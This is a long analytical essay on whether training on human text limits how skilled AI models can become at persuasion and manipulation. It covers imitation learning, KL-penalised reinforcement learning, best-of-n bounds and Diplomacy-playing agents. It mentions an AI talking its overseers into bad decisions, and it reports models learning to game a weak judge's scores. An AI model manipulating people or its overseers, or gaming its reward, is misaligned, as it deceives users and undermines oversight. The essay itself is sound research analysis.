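# Whether imitating human text caps AI manipulation at human skill levels

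## The argument that human text sets a ceiling

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text will continue. Developers build these models from enormous collections of human writing, and the models have turned out to be good at changing people's minds. If they become much better at it, they could make fraud and propaganda more effective, or an AI system could talk its own overseers into a bad decision. A common reassuring argument is that a model that learned persuasion from human writing should end up about as persuasive as people, and society has long experience of living with persuasive people. Whether that argument holds depends a good deal on how developers train the models.

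### How a model acquires its skill

The first stage is pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough rounds, the model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a begging letter much as a person who writes them would.

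Pretraining is a kind of imitation learning. It trains a system to reproduce the choices recorded in examples, without scoring how well those choices worked. A collection of sales letters, for example, includes some that sold well and some that nobody answered. Unless the surrounding text records which letters succeeded, nothing in pretraining favours the more persuasive ones.

Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, trains the model on scores. The model writes replies, each reply is scored, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people or from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict the score an output would get. For an ordinary chatbot, the score reflects what human raters like. A developer who wanted a persuasive model could instead use a reward model that predicts how far each reply would shift a listener's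 opinion.

Reward models make mistakes, and training that pushes hard for a high score tends to exploit them. The result can be flattery, repetition or gibberish that the reward model overrates. To guard against this, developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and penalize the new model for departing from it. The penalty is based on KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This KL penalty is subtracted from the reward and grows with the divergence, so training favors a reply that the reference model would almost never write only if it brings a lot of extra reward.

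### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through fair or unfair communication. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. Deception means causing someone to believe something false for one's own gain.

Suppose a roofer wants to sell a new roof to a recently widowed woman. If he shows her the rot in the rafters and compares the price of repair with the price of replacement, he is only persuading her. If the rafters are sound and he tells her they are rotten, he is deceiving her, which makes his persuasion manipulative. He could also manipulate her without deceiving her, by calling late in the evening, a week after the funeral, and repeating until she signs that her husband would have wanted the house looked after.

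Experimenters can measure whether someone's opinion changed much more easily than they can judge whether the method that changed it was fair, so much of the evidence about manipulation is really about persuasion.

### Four premises

Applied to manipulation, the ceiling argument needs four premises:

1. The model's skill comes from human text.
2. A copy cannot exceed its source.
3. Later training keeps the model close to that text.
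4. Only manipulation above the human level is dangerous.

The first three put a limit on the model's skill. The fourth turns the limit into a reason not to worry.

People usually meet the first two as a claim about intelligence in general. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, in the newsletter AGI Friday (2026), calls it a common argument. The blog post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* lays out the steps before rejecting them. According to the argument, people wrote the internet, so a model could predict it by modelling those people, and nothing in its training pushes it to know what they did not know. For instance, nobody has the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears nowhere online, and a model can predict everything online without it.

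Cohen and Hutter give a much more careful defence of something like the ceiling in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, though they write about human extinction rather than manipulation. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitation learner that did so would be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. They extend the argument to fiction. Someone writing a story about an all-conquering AI has no working plan of conquest to put in it, and a model that imitates the writer would not produce one either. A similar argument can be made about manipulation. A novelist can describe a character whom nobody can resist, but the character's lines will only be as persuasive as the novelist could make them.

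The argument is good, but it covers less than a defender of the ceiling needs. Cohen and Hutter vouch only for systems that learn by imitation. They think reinforcement learners and other long-term planners could be very dangerous, because their training aims at competence and not at likeness to people. A model trained in both ways falls between the two groups, so applying the argument to it depends heavily on the third premise. The argument is also less reassuring about manipulation than about conquest, because no human has ever conquered the world but many have talked others out of their savings. A model that perfectly imitated a skilled swindler would be just as good at swindling people.

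Each of the four premises can fail even if the other three hold. Some online text records the work of things that are better than people at their task. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games that the chess program Stockfish plays against itself. Even if a human typed the moves into a web page, a model that predicted them well would have to play chess at Stockfish's level. It would play better than humans without exceeding its source, which is Stockfish. Persuasive writing is also becoming less purely human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, though a post is not more persuasive just because a machine wrote it.

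The second premise can fail even if a model is trained only on human text and gets no further training. People's mistakes vary, so a model that picks the most likely move or sentence may avoid them. A commenter on the GPT-N post points to the Maia chess programs, each of which learned from human games at one fixed rating. As far as the commenter knows, the weaker Maias play much better than the people whose games they learned from. There are also formal results on this effect. Another commenter argues that human experts specialise, so a model that only matched each expert in that expert's own field would still be more capable overall than any of them.

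Suppose that pretraining leaves the model exactly at the human level, and that a developer then trains it on measured changes of opinion with a weak KL penalty, or none. The third premise is then false, and the training rewards whatever changes opinions, including approaches that nobody ever wrote down. A third commenter on the same post argues for a different ceiling, that human feedback can improve a model only up to the intelligence of the feedback process. That is plausible when raters have to judge whether a proof is correct. It seems much weaker for persuasion, because listeners supply the score by changing their minds and don't need to understand what moved them.

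The fourth premise is independent of the other three. If it is false, the ceiling may be real but protect nobody. The developer would still have a model with the skill of a competent fraudster, able to hold as many conversations at once as the developer can pay to run. If one of the first three premises is false, the ceiling is unproven, though a particular model may stay under it for some other reason, such as too little computing power.

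### What "human level" could mean

The ceiling argument also assumes that human skill has a single level. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give an idea of how widely it varies. A persuader tried, by text chat, to move a stranger towards one of ten positions on British policy. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The persuasive effect is the shift in average opinion compared with a control group, whose members had a neutral chat.

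| Persuaders | Persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the UK public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Roughly the top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

A system that scored 7 on this scale would be well above the average person, level with professionals and below the debaters. Even "expert" is a loose word here, because the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations and did no better than gifted amateurs.

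The upper limit of human skill is harder to measure. The highest estimate for any one person among the public, the tournament winners and the debaters was 9.9 points, but nobody has tested history's great swindlers and demagogues this way, so that limit is unknown. The ceiling argument does not specify which level of human skill it means. The training text includes the best persuaders' writing along with everyone else's, and a model that imitates all of it could perform near the average or near the top.

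Whether AI outperforms humans depends as much on what the comparison holds equal as on which humans it includes. The elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each one. The AI systems averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of under two points either way. Without those limits, when the only thing held equal was that each side got one conversation, the AI beat them by 4.1 points.

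The answer changes again if we measure influence per hour or per campaign. Suppose an AI is no better than an elite debater in any single exchange. It sends replies of the same length and quality at the same speed, and each conversation lasts 14 minutes, the median in the study, and moves the listener by the same 8.3 points on average. A person who works eight hours without a break can have 34 conversations. One copy of the AI, running day and night, can have 102, and a thousand copies can have 102,000, which is 3,000 times the person's daily total. The canvassers' 10,000 career conversations would take a person 294 working days at 34 a day, and would take the thousand copies 140 minutes.

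The arithmetic leaves out the need for willing listeners. A persuader with a thousand copies is limited by the number of people willing to talk to it rather than by skill or time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey, and that identity checks on online platforms may keep an AI away from its targets.

### Predicting a text and being its author

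The second premise has drawn the most argument, much of it about Eliezer Yudkowsky's short post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky has long written about the dangers of AI, and he uses "GPT", OpenAI's name for its language models, to refer to all models of that type. The post argues that predicting a text is a different task from writing it and can be far harder.

One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns text into a scrambled string. Anyone with a computer can run it forwards, but for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. The person who wrote the page only had to choose some words, run the function, and paste the hash in front of them. A model that processes the page from left to right gets the hash first and has to predict the words. To do that reliably,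 it would have to break the function, which the writer could never have done. So the writer's skill doesn't limit the skill that the prediction task rewards.

Ordinary writing shares this feature with hashes, in milder form. AGI Friday borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case notes on a disease that none of them understands. They only have to record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. A model that must predict the fever from the cough will do better if it works out how the disease behaves. Something similar should hold for persuasion. A transcript of a sales call contains the customer's answers as well as the salesman's pitch, and a model that predicts those answers well has to learn what persuades customers, perhaps better than the salesman did.

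This also makes "copy" a doubtful word for what pretraining produces. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares the training task to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person adding numbers is thinking about neither. Similarly, training on prediction shapes a model's internal machinery without determining its form, and that machinery need not resemble the human reasoning behind the text.

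The replies under Yudkowsky's post mostly accept that prediction isn't capped at the human level, but they dispute how much follows for real models. Jan Kulveit objects that the difficulty of a task tells you very little about whoever is attempting it. Trying to predict lottery numbers, which is impossible, doesn't make people any cleverer. A real model has limited computing power and will use it where each unit improves prediction most, which is unlikely to be on inverting hashes. Paul Christiano makes the same point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random.

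Christiano also asks whether a model's useful results come from intelligence it developed to predict people, or from reproducing, step by step, the way people think. He suggests testing this by having the model predict how a news story turns out, then having it predict a person reasoning aloud about how the story turns out. The better the second method does relative to the first, the more the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. If its ability to persuade comes mostly from such copying, human text would limit it in practice, even though nothing in the mathematics of prediction requires that limit.

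Another commenter, titotal, makes the best case for the ceiling. A future GPT trained only on chess games between humans would learn to play like a very good human, because that is what it has to predict. Stockfish, which is designed to be good at chess, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replies that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training games name the winner first, a user can prompt the model for a game that White wins and may get better moves than any human would play. Titotal does not rule this out, but still sees it as pattern-matching on human games. The same reasoning applies fairly well to persuasion. If training texts announce that someone changed their mind before showing the conversation that persuaded them, a user can prompt the model for a successful conversation. Without such announcements, a pretrained model that continues a clumsy sales pitch will probably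 continue it clumsily, however much it has learned about customers.

All of these replies concern models that have only been pretrained. According to a later review comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the capabilities of such models were an academic question by 2024, because developers were by then also using reinforcement learning from human feedback and text written by other models. This change matters a lot for persuasion, because a developer can now score a model's sales pitch by what the customer does next.

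## How a model trained to imitate people can exceed each of them

Language models rarely meet the assumptions under which a copy provably cannot exceed its source.

### What counts as exceeding the source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for an imitator that outperforms everyone it learned from. Suppose that k people produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues call them experts, however weak they are. A reward function gives a score r(x, y) to each answer y to each question x, and R is the average score that a person or model can expect over a set of test questions. The model transcends its sources if

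R(model) > max[R(expert 1), R(expert 2), …, R(expert k)].

The model has to beat the best expert's overall average, which it can do without answering any question that would stump every expert, much as a decathlete can win the decathlon without winning a single event. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) also describes a harder test, in which the model must beat whichever person is best at each question.

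The first result in *Transcendence* supports the view that imitation caps a model's skill at human levels. It assumes that all the experts answer the same kinds of question and that the model copies them perfectly. Each of the model's answers is then a random draw from what the experts would have said, so its expected score is the average of theirs. If three advisers are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so the model's expected score can't exceed the best expert's.

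*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways around this result into three types: averaging out people's errors, drawing on the right specialist for each question, and combining knowledge that no single person had all of.

### Averaging out independent errors

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though each adviser is still right only 60% of the time.

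Lowering a language model's temperature has much the same effect as taking a vote among the experts it imitates. Temperature controls how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, it picks each answer with the probability the model assigns it. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most likely answer, which is the one most of the experts would have given.

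Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on written records of human games from Lichess, a free chess website, limiting each model to games by players rated up to a certain level. They then measured the models' ratings in games against the chess engine Stockfish. Near temperature 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

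Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder. Because different players blunder in different ways, each blunder is less common than the sensible move, so the model favors the sensible move at low temperature.

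Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but random slips don't fully explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Lowering the temperature also improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test. Zhang and colleagues caution that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

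When people's errors are independent, averaging can make a model much more accurate than any of the people it imitates. Abreu and colleagues created an artificial world of facts with invented names, so that no model could have already learned them. They gave each simulated expert a random share of correct facts and filled the rest with errors. A small language model trained on 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. Averaging works even though each expert is usually wrong, because about 20 of the 100 agree on the right answer while the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones.

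Persuasion is a less promising case. The most likely fundraising letter is a typical one, which may not raise the most money. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the crowd already has. If the three advisers were each right only 40% of the time, their majority would be right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 such advisers would be right about 2% of the time. Many sales emails open with "I hope this email finds you well," and a model at low temperature will probably open that way too, whether or not it helps.

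People are also bad at predicting what persuades. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked political professionals and members of the public to predict how well 172 campaign messages on 21 issues would work. The professionals did no better than the public, and according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, neither group did much better than chance. In a smaller study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

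Averaging can work even when individual intuitions are weak. If advisers are each right just 51% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 is right about 58% of the time, and a majority vote of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. The internet has enough advisers, but independence is harder to get, because persuaders read the same handbooks and copy one another's campaigns, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share.

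Some people write better arguments than others. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* reports that people who are ready to admit they might be wrong are one of the groups with an advantage. Pretraining gives their writing no extra weight, so sampling at a low temperature pulls the model towards the most common style.

Averaging could still make a model steadier. A persuader can lose a listener with one insult or one contradiction, just as a chess player can lose a game with one blunder. A model that sticks to likely replies should make fewer such mistakes than a tired or irritated person.

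### Drawing on the right specialist

People mostly write about what they know, so a model that imitates many people can outscore each of them, even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, a doctor does the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each of them scores 60%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a faithful copy of their combined writing also scores 60%. But if the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the doctor wrote 90% of the medical text, the copy scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, because it mostly answers each question as the expert in that subject would.

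Abreu and colleagues state the condition formally. For two experts a and b, a model can transcend this way only if

E[(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

Here r(a, x) is expert a's expected score on question x, g(a | x) is the probability that a text about x came from a, and E is the average over the test questions. The condition requires that experts who are better on a topic also tend to write more of the text about it.

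The artificial world's facts covered 5,000 topics, and the simulated experts had different specialities. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model that learned from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. It did better the more strictly the experts kept to their own topics. Unlike averaging, learning from specialists can work when non-experts all share the same misconception, as long as the people who know better write more about the subject.

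Having learned from many kinds of people probably helps a persuader a great deal. A canvasser who argues for a tax on landlords may meet an accountant, a builder and a pensioner who rents out one flat. Few canvassers can answer all three in detail, but a model has learned from accountants, builders and landlords and can use whichever knowledge fits the objection. The advantage will be largest if listeners respond to the number of facts they hear, which later tests of AI persuaders have measured.

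The condition is much less likely to hold for skill in persuasion. Cunningham points out that on subjects such as conspiracy theories and partisan politics, the people who talk most may be the least accurate, and a model that imitates them will do badly. Writing about how to persuade may have a similar problem, because much of it comes from people selling marketing courses, while skilled swindlers have good reason not to publish their methods.

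### Combining what no single person knew

In the artificial world, one simulated expert might know who founded a company, and another might know that founder's native language. Neither could name the native language of the company's founder, but a model that had learned from both might be able to. Abreu and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model and tested it on such questions. It recalled the individual facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly. Guessing based on which answers were common would have scored 20%.

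Training on more varied wordings of the same facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, the founder's name, raised it to over 60%. This splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. Developers now routinely train models to reason in writing before they answer, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to current models.

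Cunningham's example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that could answer questions in Catalan although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. He infers that it could answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. Similar combinations could help a persuader. Selling a fake cancer cure takes an oncologist's vocabulary and a swindler's sense of timing. Few people have both, but the training text contains writing by oncologists and by swindlers. There is less evidence that models can combine skills like these than that they have broad knowledge, because the experiment combined pairs of facts rather than skills.

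An imitator might also learn patterns that none of its sources noticed, as with the disease in the doctors' case notes, but whether it uses them may depend on the request. In Cunningham's example, a model asked where Venus will be on 16 June should answer as a person would, mistakes included. It might do better if asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because the planet's real motion shaped all the earlier records. Similarly, a model asked for a persuasive letter may reproduce people's ideas about persuasion, but if asked to predict a reader's reply, it may draw on what it has learned about readers.

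*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues that a model could learn the laws of planetary motion from an astronomer's records, but acknowledges that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. People's reactions to an argument are much messier than orbits, so nobody should assume that a model has found the laws behind those reactions.

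### Where imitation falls short of the people it copies

Pure imitation often produces something weaker than its sources. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence from several games. The weaker Maia chess programs may outplay the people they imitate, but from one version to the next, the programs improve much less than the players they copy. The version that imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of rating points weaker than they were. A 200-point rating gap means that the stronger side scores about three-quarters of the available game points. In Go, programs that learned only by imitating top experts and masters reached at most a mid-level expert standard.

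Imitation fell further short in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Jacob and colleagues set eight programs against one another in random groups of seven, using a version of the game without messages. An average program would have scored about 14%. The program that only imitated human players scored 7.9%. Another program used the same imitation model as an anchor for search, working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one, and scored 32.9%.

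The most likely explanation is that a record of moves contains a player's decisions but not the calculation behind them. Stronger players calculate more. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites research in which people's planning depth grew with their expertise. The exception among the Maia programs fits this explanation, because the strongest one kept up with the players it imitated only in the fastest games, where nobody has much time to plan.

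Adding search can close most of the gap without any new source of knowledge. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that learned only from human games, including which positions tend to win. With a modest amount of search, its strength came within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average, across levels from beginner to grandmaster. Versions without search did much worse. The human games therefore contained most of the knowledge the program needed, but copying moves was not enough to use it. More recently, *Matilda* (2026) adds search to a model of human play to predict the moves of players rated above 2500.

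How much planning persuasion needs depends on the task. Writing a single message takes little, so an imitator should do it fairly well. Cunningham surveyed six early papers on persuasive text and found that language models did about as well as the average person. A romance fraud that runs for months before the first request for money needs a plan, and imitation alone would probably be weaker there because the plan isn't visible in the messages the victim receives.

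Diplomacy with messages comes closer to real persuasion, because players have to talk one another into alliances. Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, combines a language model with strategic planning. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games between Cicero and human players. Before each round of talks, the players recorded their intended moves. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move they had not planned. Cicero won 20 of the games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade humans succeeded, compared with 21.1% of humans' attempts to persuade one another.

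The result is evidence that a model trained to imitate people does not easily exceed them at persuasion, but Cicero is an old system, and the wording of its messages may not have been the main problem. The players knew that a program was in the game and often worked out which player it was. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, even though Cicero broke its promises less often than people did.

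Some of the best-known cases of machines surpassing their teachers show what training on results can add, but provide little evidence about imitation. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* cites AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from human games and went on to beat the best players. But AlphaGo also learned from the results of games against itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits that kind of reward-driven learning for AlphaGo's most famous move, which broke rules that Go players learn as children. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own.

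### What human text leaves out about persuasion

A model can imitate only what people recorded. In Cunningham's mathematical model, if people write down only part of what they have observed, the imitator matches them on that part and does worse than they do on the rest. Politicians' speeches and published advertisements are easy to find, but the private conversations of the best manipulators mostly are not, because a fraudster doesn't transcribe his calls and a controlling husband doesn't publish what he says at dinner. Court records and victims' memoirs describe some of these conversations, but usually in summary, leaving out the hundreds of small exchanges through which the victims were manipulated.

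Text also leaves out the speaker's voice. A transcript of a sermon loses the pauses, the preacher's face and the rest of the congregation. This matters less for a program that persuades only by text chat, since it can't use those things anyway, but more when someone compares such a program with a person in the room.

Some persuasive power comes from who is speaking. Advice from a woman's brother or doctor carries more weight with her than the same words from a stranger. Reputation also affects language models, which are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). A model can learn to write like trusted people, but it may not be trusted itself unless it also pretends to be one of them.

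The most important thing missing from persuasive writing is probably a record of whether it worked. Chess games on Lichess come with both players' ratings and the outcome, so a program can learn what strong play looks like and produce it on request. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes one such program, Maia-2, which imitates players at any of 11 levels and reproduces their typical mistakes. Persuasive writing has no ratings, so a model asked to write like a great orator or a top salesman has little to go on except people's opinions about who is persuasive, and people are bad at judging how persuasive even a single message is.

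Some records of persuasion do include its results. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a large archive of experiments that political campaigns had run on their own messages. A sales transcript also includes the result if it continues until the customer signs.

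## How far a penalty for leaving human text limits persuasion

Once a developer trains a persuader by reinforcement learning on records of which messages worked, the KL penalty is the main thing keeping the model's writing close to human text. The penalty limits how unusual that writing can become. Whether it also limits the model's persuasiveness depends on how unusual very persuasive writing is.

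### The penalised objective

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective. The model receives a prompt x and writes a reply y, and training tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, r(x, y) is the reward for the reply, and β is a number that the developer chooses to set the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is also an average over the replies that the model in training writes:

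KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

If the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to write a reply, that reply counts as ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, in this average. Training software usually estimates the total by adding up each token's contribution (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*).

The objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] must be the same for every reply. Solving for π gives the formula that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

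π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Z(x) then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model writes a dull fundraising letter 999 times in 1,000 and a gripping one once, and the gripping letter moves opinion by 5 points more. With a penalty weight β of 1, training multiplies the gripping letter's odds by e⁵, about 148, and the trained model writes it 13% of the time. With β at 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model writes it 96% of the time. If the reference model wrote the gripping letter only once in a billion times, the trained model would write it about twice in 100,000, even with the weaker penalty.

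A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability of a whole reply can be extremely small. If some string of nonsense syllables could hypnotise its readers, the penalty would probably stop the model from producing it. A model that always produced a string of 300 tokens, each with a reference probability of one in 1,000 given the tokens before it, would have a KL divergence of over 2,000 nats from the reference model.

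### What a few nats can buy

Any exact letter is very improbable because there are so many ways to word one, so the relevant probability for persuasion is that of a kind of letter, such as one that opens with a named child and asks for a specific sum. If the reference model writes that kind with probability p, a new model that always writes it, and otherwise words it as the reference model would, incurs a penalty of −ln p.

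| How often the reference model writes this kind of reply | Cost of always writing it (nats) | Cost per token over 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 0.07 |

The model would incur a penalty of 0.05 nats per token if it made every token it wrote about 5% more likely than before. A reader who compared the two models sentence by sentence could easily miss a difference that small. If the model wrote the one-in-1,000 letter only half the time instead of always, the total penalty would fall to 2.8 nats.

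The penalty does little to stop a model from reaching the top of the human range of persuasive skill. If one in 1,000 of the persuasive texts that a model imitates came from a brilliant persuader, always writing like that persuader would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats. The model would also need a reward that identifies such writing.

A model can exceed the human range of persuasive skill without writing anything that looks inhuman. Suppose a conversation has 20 moments at which a persuader can respond well or badly, and the reference model responds well half the time, independently at each. It gets all 20 right in about one in a million conversations, which for a canvasser who holds 10,000 conversations in a career would be about once in a hundred careers. A model that got all 20 right every time would incur a penalty of 13.9 nats per conversation, though each of its replies would be one that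 people give constantly.

The best argument for the ceiling is that a developer can set the penalty's weight, β, high enough to outweigh the benefit of even a 14-nat change. If β is 1 and the reward is the shift in opinion in points, a conversation has to gain nearly 14 points to offset the penalty for such a change, which is more than the whole effect of a coached elite debater. But a developer who wants a persuasive model has no reason to choose a high β except to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

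### Choosing the best of several replies

A developer can also depart from the reference model without training it further. In best-of-n sampling, the model drafts n replies, a reward model scores them, and the software sends the highest-scoring one. The resulting departure from the reference model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats,

and it equals that amount when no two replies can tie. The formula follows from the ranking of the replies. A reply that beats a fraction u of everything the reference model might write becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the result.

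There is also a bound on what any departure can gain. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's replies follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β) slides the whole curve upwards by σ²/β and costs σ²/(2β²) nats. No other model gains more at the same cost, so

gain in average reward ≤ σ × √(2 × KL).

Best-of-n sampling comes close to this bound:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain at that KL | Gain from best-of-n |
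|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.8σ | 1.6σ |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4σ | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 5.1σ | 4.9σ |

The row for 12 matters because experimenters have used best-of-12 sampling on AI persuaders. Because of the square root, doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence.

Suppose a reference model is as persuasive as the professional canvassers in the British experiments with human persuaders, at 6.9 points, and its conversations vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 1 point. Matching the coached debaters' 9.7 points would then take at least 3.9 nats per conversation, and passing the best estimate for any one person, 9.9 points, would take about 4.5. If the standard deviation were half a point, the same gains would take 16 and 18 nats. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much conversations differ in persuasiveness, which is hard to measure because different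 listeners react differently to the same words.

The bound is probably too high at the extreme, because opinions can only move so far. Nobody knows whether the persuasiveness of conversations follows a normal curve out to the one-in-a-million case. The reward in the formula is also only the reward model's prediction. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports on models that learned to get high scores from a weak judge, another language model that graded their replies. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar exploitation of the weak judge's errors with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A model trained on predicted shifts of opinion could likewise learn to raise the predictions without persuading listeners. That is a practical obstacle to superhuman persuasion, though the penalty does not create it.

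The penalty is also lopsided because it discourages a model from writing what the reference model would not write, but does very little to stop it from abandoning most of what the reference model would write. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a model can therefore collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours with little penalty if the reference model already shows them. A fundraising model could stop explaining how a charity spends its money and write only letters that make readers feel guilty.

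### A test in Diplomacy

Researchers have tested a penalty of this kind by having programs play Diplomacy without messages against people. Jacob and colleagues anchored their program to a model of human play with a method called piKL, which lowers a player's reward by a number λ times the KL divergence from the human model. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* and used it to train two versions of an agent, Diplodocus.

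The method has four parts:

1. A neural network learns from records of human games to predict people's moves. This network is the anchor, and it stays fixed.
2. On each turn, the program lists up to 30 likely moves for each player and runs many rounds of imagined play. In each round, a player picks move a with a probability proportional to exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]. Q(a) is the move's average result in earlier rounds, τ(a) is its probability under the anchor, and κ is a number that generally shrinks as the rounds go on.
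3. In every round, the program draws a fresh λ for each player, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1. It thereby treats its opponents as a mixture of people who play by habit and people who calculate. For its own real move, it uses the lowest value, except on the first turn.
4. The program plays many games against itself, learning to judge positions and to propose better moves.

Once κ is close to zero, the formula in the second step becomes τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), up to rescaling. This is the same as the solution for language models, with λ in place of β.

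Bakhtin and colleagues entered the two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. An average player would score about 14%. Among the 48 participants with more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores, 27% and 26%. They ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions. Three expert players judged the games without knowing who had played which side, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest program.

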